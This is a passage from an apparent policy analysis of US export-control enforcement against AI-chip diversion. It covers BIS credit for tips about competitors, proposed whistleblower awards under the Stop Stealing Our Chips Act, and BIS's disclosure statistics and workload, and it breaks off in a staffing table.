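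The assumed 25% may be too high. Before September 2024, the guidelines generally took 25% to 40% off the base penalty for exceptional cooperation in a case the firm had not disclosed, but a tip was only one way to show such cooperation. BIS deleted that range in the same rule that added the second test for tips, so firms have another reason to expect credit, but the amount is harder to estimate.

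The same rule raised the possible value of the credit by lifting the caps on base penalties. In an undisclosed case that was not egregious, the old credit range was worth at most $62,500 to $100,000 per violation. On a $10 million sale today, 25% of the highest base penalty would be $2.5 million. But a firm can't rely on getting the credit, since even Bosch, which cooperated fully, received no visible discount.

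Lew adds that BIS could refuse the credit if it already knew about the violation, even if the reporting firm had no way of knowing that. A future administration could also drop the credit before the firm needs it.

The credit is worth most to firms that expect to break the rules again and least to those with the cleanest records. It also slightly weakens the deterrent for a firm that has earned it, because that firm can expect a smaller penalty for its next violation. BIS may reasonably accept this, since large exporters probably see more of the trade than small ones do.

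### Lost sales, and reasons to stay quiet

For many companies, winning back business is probably a stronger motive than the credit. According to the memo, BIS did not want firms to "suffer in silence" while competitors kept making sales they had turned down. If the server maker would have earned $2 million a year from the Malaysian customer, and a tip has a one-in-five chance of winning that business back, the tip is worth $400,000 a year, more than three times the large exporter's credit in the table. Some firms no doubt also want to stop exports that harm national security, a motive Lew mentions.

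Tips can also change the behaviour of the firms they might expose. Levin, Houle and Onwuchekwa-Banogu (2024) warn in *Export Controls Experts Comment on Enhancements to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies* that if a company stays silent about its own violation, a competitor may report it and "bank cooperation credit". The company could then also lose its own credit for disclosing.

In the earlier example of a $10 million sale, where silence would make the case egregious, disclosure is cheaper than silence if the chance of detection is above 30%. A firm that thinks BIS has a 20% chance of finding the violation on its own would keep quiet. If the firm also sees a separate 15% chance that a rival will successfully report it, the combined chance is 32%, and disclosure becomes slightly cheaper. A credible threat of tips could therefore lead firms to disclose even if rivals send few tips.

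A tip also draws attention to the firm that sends it, however. Lew notes that BIS may expect the tipper to answer follow-up questions and make employees available for interviews, and that agents could also ask about the tipper's own exports. Those questions are riskiest for a large exporter with an uneven record, which is also the kind of firm that would benefit most from the credit.

Business relationships can also discourage reporting. Two server makers may share a chip supplier and distributors, so a company that reports a distributor could lose a sales channel. If the tipper learned of the suspicious order from a customer under a confidentiality agreement, its lawyers would want to check the agreement first. BIS can withhold the tipper's name, but if only three companies bid for an order, the rival may guess who complained. The rival could then refuse to deal with the tipper or report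 it to BIS, so companies that know of each other's lapses may prefer not to report them.

### Tips meant to hurt a rival

*How Does the Government Learn About Export Violations?* (McVey, 2021) gives several hypothetical examples of self-interested tips. In one, a company loses contracts to a competitor, hears from industry sources that the competitor is shipping without licences, and makes an anonymous call. In another, a party to a lawsuit threatens to report export violations unless the other side settles, then submits the BIS tip form when the other side refuses. McVey warns that this may create legal or ethical problems in the litigation.

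A tip can be accurate even if the company reporting it wants to hurt a competitor. A company trying to win back a customer has good reason to notice a rival's unlicensed sales, and BIS would lose useful information if it ignored everyone with something to gain. A worse problem is a wrong or deliberately misleading tip that forces an innocent firm into months of legal work.

The terms of the credit offer some protection against tips meant to burden a rival, because a tip earns credit only if it leads to an enforcement action. But a company that mainly wants to burden its rival may be satisfied without the credit if agents visit the rival's offices and customers start to worry.

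Screening can remove the easiest mistakes. If a tipper claims that a rival has no licence, an analyst can check. An agent can ask a named tipper how it knows, whether it has documents, and whether it is suing the company it has accused. None of this works as well with an anonymous tip, and BIS would have to rely more on its own records before contacting anyone. Screening is also poor at catching a tip that is accurate about one shipment but omits the facts that made it lawful. The agent may have to contact the accused firm to learn those facts.

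### Why antitrust leniency is stronger

Competition authorities have long rewarded firms for reporting other firms. In the United States, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to report it can avoid criminal prosecution if it meets the Justice Department's conditions, which include full cooperation. The other members can't get the same protection, so each has a reason to report first.

A cartel member that reports took part in the offence, so it knows who attended the meetings and what prices they agreed, and it may have the emails. Reporting removes a criminal risk it already faces. A firm that reports an export competitor usually had no part in the offence and has no liability for it. In return for reporting, it gets an unspecified discount on a penalty it may never face.

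A company reporting a competitor also has much weaker evidence than one reporting itself. An exporter may see that a rival won an order, charged an unusual price or delivered surprisingly fast, but it seldom sees the rival's licence, the end-user statement or the emails in which someone approved the sale. A competitor that saw GlobalFoundries' deliveries to SJ Semiconductor would have had no obvious way to tell the licensed ones from the others.

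Even a competitor that knew the facts might misjudge the law. It could wrongly conclude that a violation was legal, as Applied Materials' own trade staff did, or it could report a lawful sale. For AI chips, the strength of a tip depends on how much chip companies can learn about each other's sales.

A participant in the diversion, such as a distributor that helped disguise the buyer, is a closer parallel to a cartel member than a competitor is. The distributor can disclose its own part and give OEE "substantial assistance" against the others, which the guidelines list separately as exceptional cooperation. It would have order files and messages that a competitor lacks. But BIS doesn't promise immunity to the first participant who comes forward, and a smuggler who is still making money has little reason to give up that income for a smaller fine.

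### What practitioners expect

Lawyers disagree about how much the credit will matter. Mondaq's *Exporters Take Note* calls it "a significant incentive". According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain*, industry lawyers and advisers thought in early 2024 that BIS's new policies could encourage more companies to report competitors. Jonathan Poling, who had worked on export cases at the Justice Department, wanted to see how enforcement developed before judging the policies. Lew is more cautious about the credit itself and says the decision to report depends on a company's resources and how much it values possible future leniency.

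BIS reported receiving more tips after the memo, but one cannot tell from that total how many came from competitors or whether the credit prompted them. Some may have come from employees, who can seek cash awards instead.

None of the published accounts of the settlements discussed earlier traces a case to a competitor's tip, and McVey's examples are plausible but hypothetical. A successful tip could easily stay hidden, since BIS protects the tipper's identity and seldom explains how an investigation began. This secrecy also makes it harder to persuade a company to seek the credit, because its lawyers cannot point to a competitor that reported another company's violation and later paid a smaller penalty for its own.

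## Rewards and protection for employees who report

A competitor rarely has proof of a violation, but an employee of the firm that committed it may have the order file, the emails and the name of the manager who approved the sale. The employee's interests also differ from the firm's. The company will pay any fine, and the people who decide whether to disclose may have approved the sale themselves. A warehouse clerk who had no part in the sale does not risk prison or a fine by reporting it, but may well lose their job.

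Insiders are especially useful for showing what a company knew. According to *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025), BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence that a company knew of the violation. The law doesn't require such evidence, as the Applied Materials case showed, but it makes a case much stronger, for example when an email shows a manager telling staff to hide the buyer's name.

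### How insiders change the firm's decision

In the earlier example of a $10 million sale, the break-even probability of detection was 30%. Suppose the firm estimates a 10% chance that BIS will find the violation on its own, and 12 employees know about it. If each employee has a 1% chance of reporting it, the total chance of detection is about 20%, and the firm stays silent. If a reward raises each employee's chance to 3%, the total is about 38%, and the firm does better to disclose.

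This assumes that the employees decide independently and that BIS acts on every report, so the real effect would be smaller. Still, a reward can lead firms to disclose even if their employees never report anything, because managers only have to fear that one might.

The effect shrinks when few people know. If only three people at a small reseller know about a diversion, the same 3% chance for each gives a total of about 18%, and the reseller stays silent. Those three may also be sharing the profit.

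### The programme that exists now

BIS has no reward programme of its own, but in 2023 it pointed whistleblowers to one at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Congress created that programme in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 and extended it to sanctions violations in 2022. An individual of any nationality can claim 10% to 30% of the money the government collects, if the information was original and the penalties exceed $1 million.

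The programme covers an export case only if the case also involves money laundering or sanctions, or is closely enough related to a case that does. A case against a chip smuggler who pays through front companies might qualify as money laundering, but the Treasury or the Justice Department has to take the enforcement action. IAPS points out that a civil penalty from BIS alone doesn't count.

That excludes some of the largest export cases. An employee who had reported Applied Materials' shipments through South Korea would probably have received nothing from FinCEN, because prosecutors took no action against the company.

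FinCEN had announced no awards by mid-2025, more than four years after Congress created the programme, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has paid any since. An employee deciding whether to risk a career by reporting may therefore have no successful claim to look at.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

On 20 May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill that would give BIS its own programme. Its sponsors, Democrat Mark Warner and Republican Mike Rounds, modelled the programme on the one at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

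Under the U.S. Senate's version of the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a person whose information leads to a fine could receive an award of 10% to 30% of what the government collects. For the $252.5 million Applied Materials fine, an award would have been between $25 million and $76 million. The Senate version sets no minimum fine for an award, but the House version keeps the $1 million threshold that IAPS describes. BIS "may" pay an award, so it could also refuse one.

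The bill mentions forfeitures of property as well as fines, but it bases awards only on fines. If agents seized a container of smuggled servers and never fined anyone, the person who reported it would apparently get nothing.

#### Who could claim

Claimants would not have to be American or work for the firm they report. The bill excludes federal employees acting within their duties and people on three US restriction lists, including the Entity List. Companies could not claim, because a whistleblower must be an individual or several individuals acting together.

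The information has to be original, which means that it must meet four conditions:

- It comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis.
- BIS doesn't already know it from any other source.
- It doesn't come entirely from news reports, court hearings or government reports, unless the person was the source for them.
- The person offers it before any official asks for it.

Because the first condition includes analysis, an engineer who took apart a Huawei chip and recognised TSMC's work could in principle qualify.

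The second condition could discourage employees from using their firm's reporting channels. Suppose an engineer tells her firm's compliance office in March about servers that have turned up in Shenzhen. The firm files a VSD in April, and she writes to BIS in May. BIS already has the information from the firm, so under the Senate text her information is no longer original. An engineer who understood this would go to BIS first.

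Compliance staff, internal auditors and managers who handle reports of legal violations generally can't claim awards for what they learn in those roles. They become eligible 120 days after reporting the problem internally, but they too could lose the award if the firm files a VSD in the meantime. They can claim sooner if the firm is obstructing an investigation, or if they reasonably believe a report is needed to prevent "significant financial harm". The second exception suits securities fraud better than chip smuggling, where the main harm is to national security.

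The bill doesn't expressly bar awards to people who took part in the violation. That could matter for chip smuggling, since the people who know most are often participants. But the bill does bar awards for information obtained by criminal means, and BIS might apply that rule to participants. The bill also offers no immunity from prosecution. IAPS notes that the exceptions for compliance staff also apply to information obtained by crime, probably more broadly than they should.

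#### Anonymity and deadlines

A whistleblower could report anonymously, including through a lawyer, but BIS could demand the person's name before paying an award. The whistleblower would also have to submit the information under penalty of perjury to qualify for an award.

BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. It would have to update the whistleblower within 90 days of the report and at least every 90 days after that, but could omit anything that might compromise an investigation. (Warner's office gives the interval as 30 days, but the text the Senate passed has 90.) BIS currently makes no such commitment to companies that report competitors.

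The 60-day deadline would also affect the firm, which could no longer get credit for disclosing once BIS opened an inquiry based on an employee's report. If BIS met the deadline after receiving a credible report, the firm would have at most about two months to disclose, and it probably wouldn't know its time was limited.

#### Protection from retaliation

An employer could not dismiss, demote, threaten or harass a whistleblower for a lawful report. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue in federal court and, if successful, would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. The employee would generally have to sue within six years of the retaliation or three years of learning the relevant facts.

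The Senate text is less clear about an employee who is fired after complaining only to a manager. It protects reports to an employer, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the Commerce Secretary. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court read a similar definition in securities law to exclude employees who had complained only internally.

#### The fund

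Fines from cases that depend on a whistleblower's information would go into a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund. BIS would use the fund to pay awards and run the programme, and could also spend it on general enforcement once it had paid all outstanding awards. At the end of each fiscal year, any remaining money would go to the Treasury, except for an amount set aside for future awards.

Supporters expect the programme to pay for itself. IAPS argues that BIS already collects enough in penalties, a median of $29 million a year since fiscal 2011, to build up the fund within a year or two. But the Senate text doesn't let BIS put fines from its ordinary cases into the fund, so BIS would have to run the programme from its existing budget until the first whistleblower case produces a fine, which could take years.

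Letting BIS spend the surplus on enforcement also gives it a financial reason to seek larger fines. IAPS would restrict the money to awards and the programme's core work. That seems sensible, though it would leave less for investigations that whistleblowers didn't start.

### The House version

Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a similar bill in the House. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* has the same 10% to 30% range but requires an award if the fine exceeds $1 million. Kean revised the text in June 2026, when he proposed adding it to the annual defence authorization bill. The table compares the Senate text with that revision, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

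| | Senate text, May 2026 | Kean's text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must BIS pay? | No | Yes, if the person qualifies |
| Smallest fine that can lead to an award | None | Over $1 million |
| BIS learns of the violation from another source first | The person can't claim | The person can claim if they were the original source |
| Time to set up the programme | 120 days | 180 days |
| Updates to the whistleblower | Within 90 days, then every 90 | Within 60 days, then every 180 |
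| Employee punished after an internal complaint only | Protection unclear | Protected |
| Employer that tries to stop a report | No separate ban | Banned |
| Money kept in the fund | Enough for expected awards | At least $100 million |

Kean's version is better for most employees. Its award is mandatory, which makes it easier to rely on than a discretionary one, and the engineer who reported the Shenzhen servers internally could still claim it after her firm disclosed them. The Senate version is better for someone whose information leads to a small fine.

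#### Where both bills stand in December 2026

Neither bill is law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Kean's bill, with amendments, by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate's bill reached the House on 21 May, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The full House does not appear to have voted on either bill.

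Kean's whistleblower proposal could also have become law as part of the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. But it is not among the floor amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, which does include another of his amendments, on counter-drone research.

The whistleblower bill doesn't seem to be part of the deal to include chip bills in the final defence package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three bills (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026) when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The three appear to be the AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security Acts, which are the subject of *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

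Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, so they could still add it. If they did not, the House would have to pass the Senate's bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### A $20 million fine, partly collected

Suppose the Senate bill becomes law. An accounts clerk at a Malaysian reseller finds two sets of invoices for $10 million of AI servers. One set names a data centre in Johor, and the other names a company in Shenzhen that could not lawfully receive the servers. She sends both to BIS through a lawyer. BIS finds her report credible within 60 days, opens an investigation, and two years later fines the reseller $20 million, the legal maximum.

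BIS can reach only the $4 million that the reseller has in an American bank account, so the clerk's award depends on that amount rather than on the $20 million.

| BIS collects | Award at 10% | Award at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| $4 million | $400,000 | $1.2 million |
| $500,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

If a colleague had reported with her, they would split the award equally. Under Kean's version, the clerk would qualify even if BIS collected only $500,000, because the $1 million threshold applies to the fine BIS imposes.

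An employee has to decide whether to report before she knows whether she will receive an award or lose her job. If she sees a one-in-five chance that her report leads to a $20 million fine, of which $4 million is collected, and expects to receive 20% of the collection, her expected award is $160,000. If she earns $30,000 a year, has an even chance of losing her job and would need two years to find another, her expected loss in wages is $30,000.

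On those numbers, she should report. But she would probably get nothing, and her losses from reporting could come years before any award. She would also have to trust BIS to pay, since the Senate text doesn't require it to. If the reseller kept no money where the US could collect it, she would get no reward, however good her evidence was.

### Whether money brings employees forward

The best-known study of who exposes corporate fraud is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. By their count, employees exposed about 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

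The study compared industries to test whether financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues a company for defrauding the government can keep part of what the government recovers. The law applies to much of health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries.

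They also found that 82% of the employees whose names became public said that, after reporting, they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

The comparison is good evidence that money leads employees to report, but it isn't a direct test of the bill. Health care differs from other industries in ways besides its rewards, and the study couldn't include frauds that nobody discovered. An employee can bring a False Claims Act suit even if the government declines to join it, but under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, an employee would get nothing unless BIS pursued the case. Grunewald suggests that Congress could allow suits like those under the False Claims Act for export violations, though a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that the False Claims Act suits were unconstitutional, and the government appealed.

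#### The SEC's record

The SEC programme is closer to the one the bill would create. Congress set it up in 2010, and by mid-2025 it had paid more than $2.2 billion in awards. In one case, insiders revealed that the brokerage Merrill Lynch had been using customers' funds for its own trading. Merrill paid $415 million in 2016, and two years later the SEC awarded three whistleblowers a combined $83 million, or 20% of that sum.

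Since each award is 10% to 30% of a penalty, Grunewald calculates that the programme had contributed to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. This shows that whistleblowers helped in large cases, but not how many of those cases the SEC would have missed without them. Grunewald calls the programme's effect on violations "understudied", but cites research suggesting that it reduced financial reporting fraud and deterred insider trading.

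The programme also attracts far more tips than it rewards. In fiscal 2024 the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It paid about $255 million to 47 individuals that year, and most of those awards were for tips from earlier years. The SEC had roughly 5,000 employees at the time, while BIS's whole enforcement unit has 299 positions.

### Objections to paying for reports

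#### Weak tips could swamp a small staff

Export violations affect fewer people than securities fraud, so BIS would probably receive far fewer tips than the SEC. But even a few hundred more could burden an agency whose head says it already has more leads than it can handle. IAPS replies that insiders would bring better leads, with documents and context, and that BIS received a 23% funding increase for fiscal 2026. The threat of a perjury charge should deter some people with nothing to report, and BIS could ban anyone who repeatedly sent reports that weren't credible.

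Those are reasonable ways to handle bad tips, but the bill would also require BIS to open a formal investigation into every credible report within 60 days, even if the violation was minor and its agents had more important cases. A deadline for deciding whether to investigate would give whistleblowers some assurance and leave BIS free to choose which cases to pursue.

#### Employees might bypass internal compliance

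If employees went to BIS before telling their company and agents were slow to respond, a shipment that the company would have stopped could go out. The SEC's experience is fairly reassuring, since three-quarters of its whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 had first tried to report the problem internally, according to IAPS. However, the SEC rewards people for reporting internally, and they can still receive an award if the company then discloses the violation.

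The Senate bill has no equivalent, and its definition of original information favours people who go directly to BIS. Kean's wording would largely fix this, but without it the objection is strong.

#### Foreign shell companies may never pay

BIS may need a foreign government's help to collect a fine from a small reseller abroad, and the reseller may be unable to pay. If BIS can't collect the fine, the reseller's employees would have little to gain from reporting. Grunewald considers this the most serious concern and the hardest to predict.

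He and IAPS both reply that many of the companies involved, including major server builders, have headquarters or substantial assets in the United States. That is true, but the employees who could then expect a large reward often don't know where the chips went. A salesperson at a Californian server maker may only suspect something, while a clerk in Malaysia has the second set of invoices.

The clerk could still earn a reward if her information implicated a company further up the supply chain. If her files showed that the American supplier knew the Johor data centre was a cover, BIS could fine the supplier and collect the fine. The reward would not work well if the reseller had deceived everyone above it.

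#### Informants abroad could be in danger

People abroad are willing to report. The SEC has received tips from more than 130 countries, and an anonymous tip preceded the arrests in Singapore over $390 million of AI servers. But American law would do little to protect foreign employees from retaliation. A clerk in Malaysia who was fired for reporting could not easily use a US court to get her job back from a local company, and a smuggler might threaten or hurt her.

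Someone who reports from China also risks action by the Chinese authorities. China broadened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security, and sending a Chinese buyer's records to a US agency could well fall under it.

The bill would keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, with exceptions. BIS might have to reveal it to the accused company in a public proceeding, and could share it with foreign police on whatever assurances of confidentiality BIS thought appropriate. BIS could require an informant's name before paying an award, but the informant could stay anonymous by giving up the award. The bill offers no visa or relocation to an informant who has to leave the country.

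## Whether the policies brought in more reports, and whether the agency can handle them

A reward programme would add to the reports that BIS already receives from firms. BIS has announced growth rates for these reports several times but has rarely published the counts behind them, so it is hard to tell how many it receives or whether the policies of 2022 to 2024 increased the number.

### The counts BIS has published

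Some of the clearest figures are about twenty years old. Of the VSDs that the Bureau of Industry and Security received and resolved in fiscal 2005, 55% involved no violation and 42% ended in a warning letter. A few years later, Kevin Delli-Colli, then the acting head of export enforcement, put the number of VSDs at about 200 a year, according to FreightWaves' *Self-disclosures continue to roll into BIS*.

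More recent numbers come from the estimates federal agencies must make of how much time their paperwork takes people. BIS's *Supporting Statement IC 0694-0058* (2020) estimated 180 VSDs a year, each taking the filer ten hours. BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure of Violations of the EAR* (2023) gave the same numbers. BIS's *Reporting of Violations of the Export Administration Regulations* (February 2026) combined VSDs and tips, and estimated that 660 people and firms a year would file one or the other.

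| Period | What BIS counted or estimated |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2005 | 97% of resolved VSDs ended with no violation found or a warning letter |
| Around 2009 | About 200 VSDs a year |
| Several years before 2016 | About 3% of VSDs led to a fine |
| 2020 and 2023 | An estimated 180 VSDs a year |
| Fiscal 2025 | 455 warning letters and 53 civil actions, from all sources |
| 2026 | An estimated 660 filers a year, VSDs and tips together |

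BIS doesn't say how the 660 reports divide between VSDs and tips, but it probably kept its old estimate of 180 VSDs and added 480 tips. At an average of 2 hours and 50 minutes, 660 reports take 1,870 hours. At ten hours each, as in the old estimate, 180 VSDs would take 1,800 of those hours. That leaves 70 hours for the other 480 reports, or about nine minutes each, which is a plausible time for filling in an online tip form.

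If so, the estimate for VSDs has not changed since 2020, although BIS was announcing large increases for part of that time. At best, it roughly indicates that BIS receives hundreds of reports a year rather than thousands, and even that is uncertain. If 42% of 180 VSDs ended in warning letters, the same share as in 2005, they would account for only about 76 of the 455 letters reported in BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Either most warning letters start with some other source, or BIS receives many more VSDs than it estimates.

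The body of that annual report contains no count of VSDs or tips. Peters' testimony of February 2026 and *Export Enforcement*, BIS's review of the unit's work in 2024, do not contain one either. BIS does not seem to have published, for any year, the share of VSDs it judges significant.

The old outcome percentages also covered only resolved cases, as Export Law Blog pointed out, and newer ones probably have the same flaw. Firms had filed 367 VSDs since 2004, and BIS had resolved 208 of them. Serious cases generally take longer, so the 159 still open may well have ended in fines more often than the rest. BIS's statement that nearly all disclosures end without a fine may therefore understate the risk for a firm with a serious violation.

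### Growth figures that don't match

In April 2023, when BIS announced that not disclosing a violation would count against a firm, it also said that the number of VSDs had not changed materially since June 2022, according to WTTL. By January 2024, Axelrod was reporting that BIS had received 80% more VSDs about serious violations in fiscal 2023 than in fiscal 2022, and 33% more reports from industry about other parties, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations*.

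The increase was smaller when the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule in September 2024, at nearly 30% for significant VSDs and nearly 20% for useful tips. Three months later, Axelrod (2024), in *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*, put the rise in significant VSDs at nearly 70%.

| Date of claim | What BIS counted | Change | Periods compared |
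|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | All VSDs | None to speak of | Before and after June 2022 |
| January 2024 | VSDs about potentially serious violations | Up about 80% | Fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023 |
| January 2024 | Industry reports about others | Up 33% | Probably the same |
| September 2024 | Significant VSDs | Up nearly 30% | 12 months before and after the policies |
| September 2024 | Industry tips that gave actionable leads | Up nearly 20% | 12 months before and after the policies |
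| December 2024 | Significant VSDs | Up nearly 70% | 18 months before and after the policy |

The April 2023 statement is consistent with the later ones because it covered all VSDs, and the total can stay flat while serious disclosures rise and minor ones fall.

The two figures for tips also measure different things. In January BIS counted all tips from industry about others, but in September it counted only those that gave its agents something to pursue. If the periods were roughly the same, useful tips grew more slowly than total tips, and the share of tips that produced a lead fell by about a tenth.

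The three figures for serious disclosures are harder to reconcile. BIS may have changed its definition between them, since it first wrote of "potentially serious" violations and later of "significant" ones. The figures also cover different periods. Fiscal 2023 began in October 2022, so about half of it had passed before the April 2023 memo. In September 2024, BIS counted from when "these policies were announced" but didn't say which memo it meant. The April 2023 memo is the most likely, because it was the one about significant violations.

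If all the figures use the same definition and the later two count from April 2023, they rule out some accounts of what happened. The invented numbers below fit all three claims. The second row assumes nothing changed until the memo.

| Serious VSDs per half-year | Oct 2021–Mar 2022 | Apr–Sep 2022 | Oct 2022–Mar 2023 | Apr–Sep 2023 | Oct 2023–Mar 2024 | Apr–Sep 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
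| An early rise | 10 | 10 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 28 |
| No rise before the memo | 10 | 10 | 10 | 26 | 0 | 25 |

In the first row, fiscal 2023 is 80% above fiscal 2022 (36 versus 20), the 12-month comparison gives 29% (36 versus 28), and the 18-month comparison gives 68% (64 versus 38). The second row fits the claims only if serious disclosures jumped after the memo, stopped for six months and then jumped again, which is hard to believe. So on these assumptions, serious disclosures had probably begun to rise before BIS said it would punish companies for not disclosing.

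Axelrod attributed the rise of nearly 80% to the harsher consequences of not disclosing, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement, Compliance, Regulatory Efforts Reflect Expanded Role for BIS*. The memo could explain a second increase in 2024, once companies and their lawyers had absorbed it, but it is a poor explanation for an increase that started six months earlier.

### Other reasons for a rise

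Export controls were also expanding. The United States imposed sweeping controls on exports to Russia in February 2022 and broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022, in the first days of fiscal 2023. Both made a large amount of previously legal trade unlawful, so more firms had something to disclose, and some of them would have disclosed it under the old policy too.

Nobody knows how many violations occur, so nobody can calculate the share that firms disclose. Suppose 1,000 serious violations occur in one year and firms disclose 50. The next year, new controls raise the number of serious violations to 2,000, and firms disclose 90. BIS could announce an 80% increase in disclosures even though the share disclosed had fallen from 5% to 4.5%.

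A rule change can also reduce the number of violations, as in a case Miller & Chevalier describe. In September 2025 BIS extended some of its controls to the affiliates of listed companies. It suspended that rule less than two months later because of trade talks with China, so a sale that would have been a violation in October could be lawful in December.

Fear of a large fine may have mattered more than any memo. Seagate's $300 million settlement came in the same month as the policy on non-disclosure. Don Pearce, a former OEE agent, told Export Compliance Daily that he wasn't surprised by the 80% figure and thought it showed that companies had become less willing to take risks. He also thought the new policies made disclosure more attractive. A firm's lawyers would have weighed the fine and the memo together, and no one can separate their effects using the published totals.

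BIS also decides which disclosures are "significant", and until September 2024 its policy did not define the term. Officials who want to show that a policy works have some reason to label more disclosures significant. They could do so without meaning to, because the policy changes what firms send. A firm with a borderline violation now has a reason to use the full track, since failing to report a significant violation can lead to a larger penalty. Its disclosure may then look more serious than the short letter it would once have written about the same facts.

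Bundling can also raise the share of disclosures that are significant. Suppose BIS receives 160 minor disclosures and 40 significant ones, so that 20% are significant. If firms combine the minor ones into 80 quarterly reports, the significant share rises to 33%, even though the number of significant disclosures hasn't changed.

Percentage increases on a small base can also mislead. If significant disclosures to BIS rose from 40 to 72, that would be an 80% increase but only 32 more reports across all US exports, and a few of those might come from firms that bought mislabelled goods from the same supplier. The published figures don't separate AI chips from other goods, so even a large increase could include no cases of chip diversion.

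Serious disclosures probably increased, because BIS reported a rise in every comparison it published. It is much less clear that the policies caused most of the increase.

### What happened when polluters could report themselves

Researchers have studied self-disclosure more thoroughly in environmental regulation. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for violations that firms disclose under its Audit Policy. It waives the whole punitive part of a fine if a firm finds the violation through a systematic audit, discloses and corrects it promptly, and meets several other conditions. It cuts that part by 75% if the firm found the violation some other way but meets the other conditions. The EPA can still recover whatever the firm gained by breaking the rules.

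In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations firms disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and more likely to concern reporting duties than emissions. Pfaff and Sanchirico doubted the EPA's claim that the policy's record was a success.

The result has more than one possible explanation. Firms may find serious violations and fix them without reporting them, or their audits may mostly turn up paperwork errors because those are the most common kind. The Audit Policy also excludes violations that cause serious actual harm, so some of the worst cases could not have qualified for the discount. BIS has no such exclusion, so disclosing even an egregious violation can halve a firm's maximum base penalty.

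But BIS offers a smaller reduction in fines than the EPA. If waiving the whole punitive fine brought in mainly reports of small violations, a 50% reduction is unlikely to bring in many reports of large ones. BIS has tried to compensate by penalising companies that don't disclose violations, which was not part of the policy that Pfaff and Sanchirico studied.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel asked which facilities disclosed and why. They compared disclosures under the same EPA policy with regulators' recent actions at each facility. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement measures such as inspections, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported.

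Both results fit Kaplow and Shavell's theory, in which a violator reports because it fears detection and expects better terms. They don't prove it, because regulators don't choose at random whom to inspect, and an inspected plant may have had more to disclose. Still, the pattern should worry an agency that hopes disclosures can replace inspections.

Some of this applies to exports better than the rest. Managers in both fields weigh the certain cost of disclosing against the uncertain cost of being caught, and in both it is easier to admit to a missing form than to serious harm. But an inspector can sample a factory's waste water, whereas a server can be three countries away from the firm that sold it, so the seller may not know of the violation, however much it fears BIS.

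An end-use check is the closest thing BIS has to a plant inspection. BIS completed 1,840 of them in fiscal 2025, about a quarter more than in calendar 2024. If Short and Toffel's finding applies, some sellers should become more willing to disclose after an official visits one of their buyers, but a seller that never hears about the visit has no new reason to worry.

Toffel and Short later reported in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) that regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that had disclosed violations, and that these facilities did improve their compliance. Even a minor disclosure can thus help an agency decide whom to leave alone. BIS might benefit in the same way, although its agents would learn little about where diverted chips are.

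### How much work the reports make

The number of reports doesn't seem overwhelming. BIS has about 150 agents and receives an estimated 660 reports a year, or between four and five per agent. Probably fewer than two of those four or five are VSDs.

Processing voluntary self-disclosures (VSDs) takes little staff time. A 2020 BIS statement allowed ten staff hours for each VSD, or 1,800 hours for 180, which is less than one full-time job. BIS added that cases it has to discover for itself cost significantly more. When a firm discloses, agents spend no time discovering the violation, and the information is usually better organised.

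Reports take the most work once they become investigations. An agent who works 2,080 hours a year and carries 25 cases, roughly the average BIS has given, has about 83 hours a year for each case. The table combines that figure with the assumptions that a quarter of VSDs are significant, that the fast track saves eight of the ten hours on every minor one, and that screening a tip takes three hours. It also assumes that tips lead to action at the same rate as bank reports. According to Axelrod, BIS analysts reviewed over 1,400 bank reports about suspected export evasion and acted on more than 160, or about one in nine.

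| Task | Calculation | Hours a year | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by the fast track | 135 minor VSDs × 8 hours | 1,080 | 0.5 |
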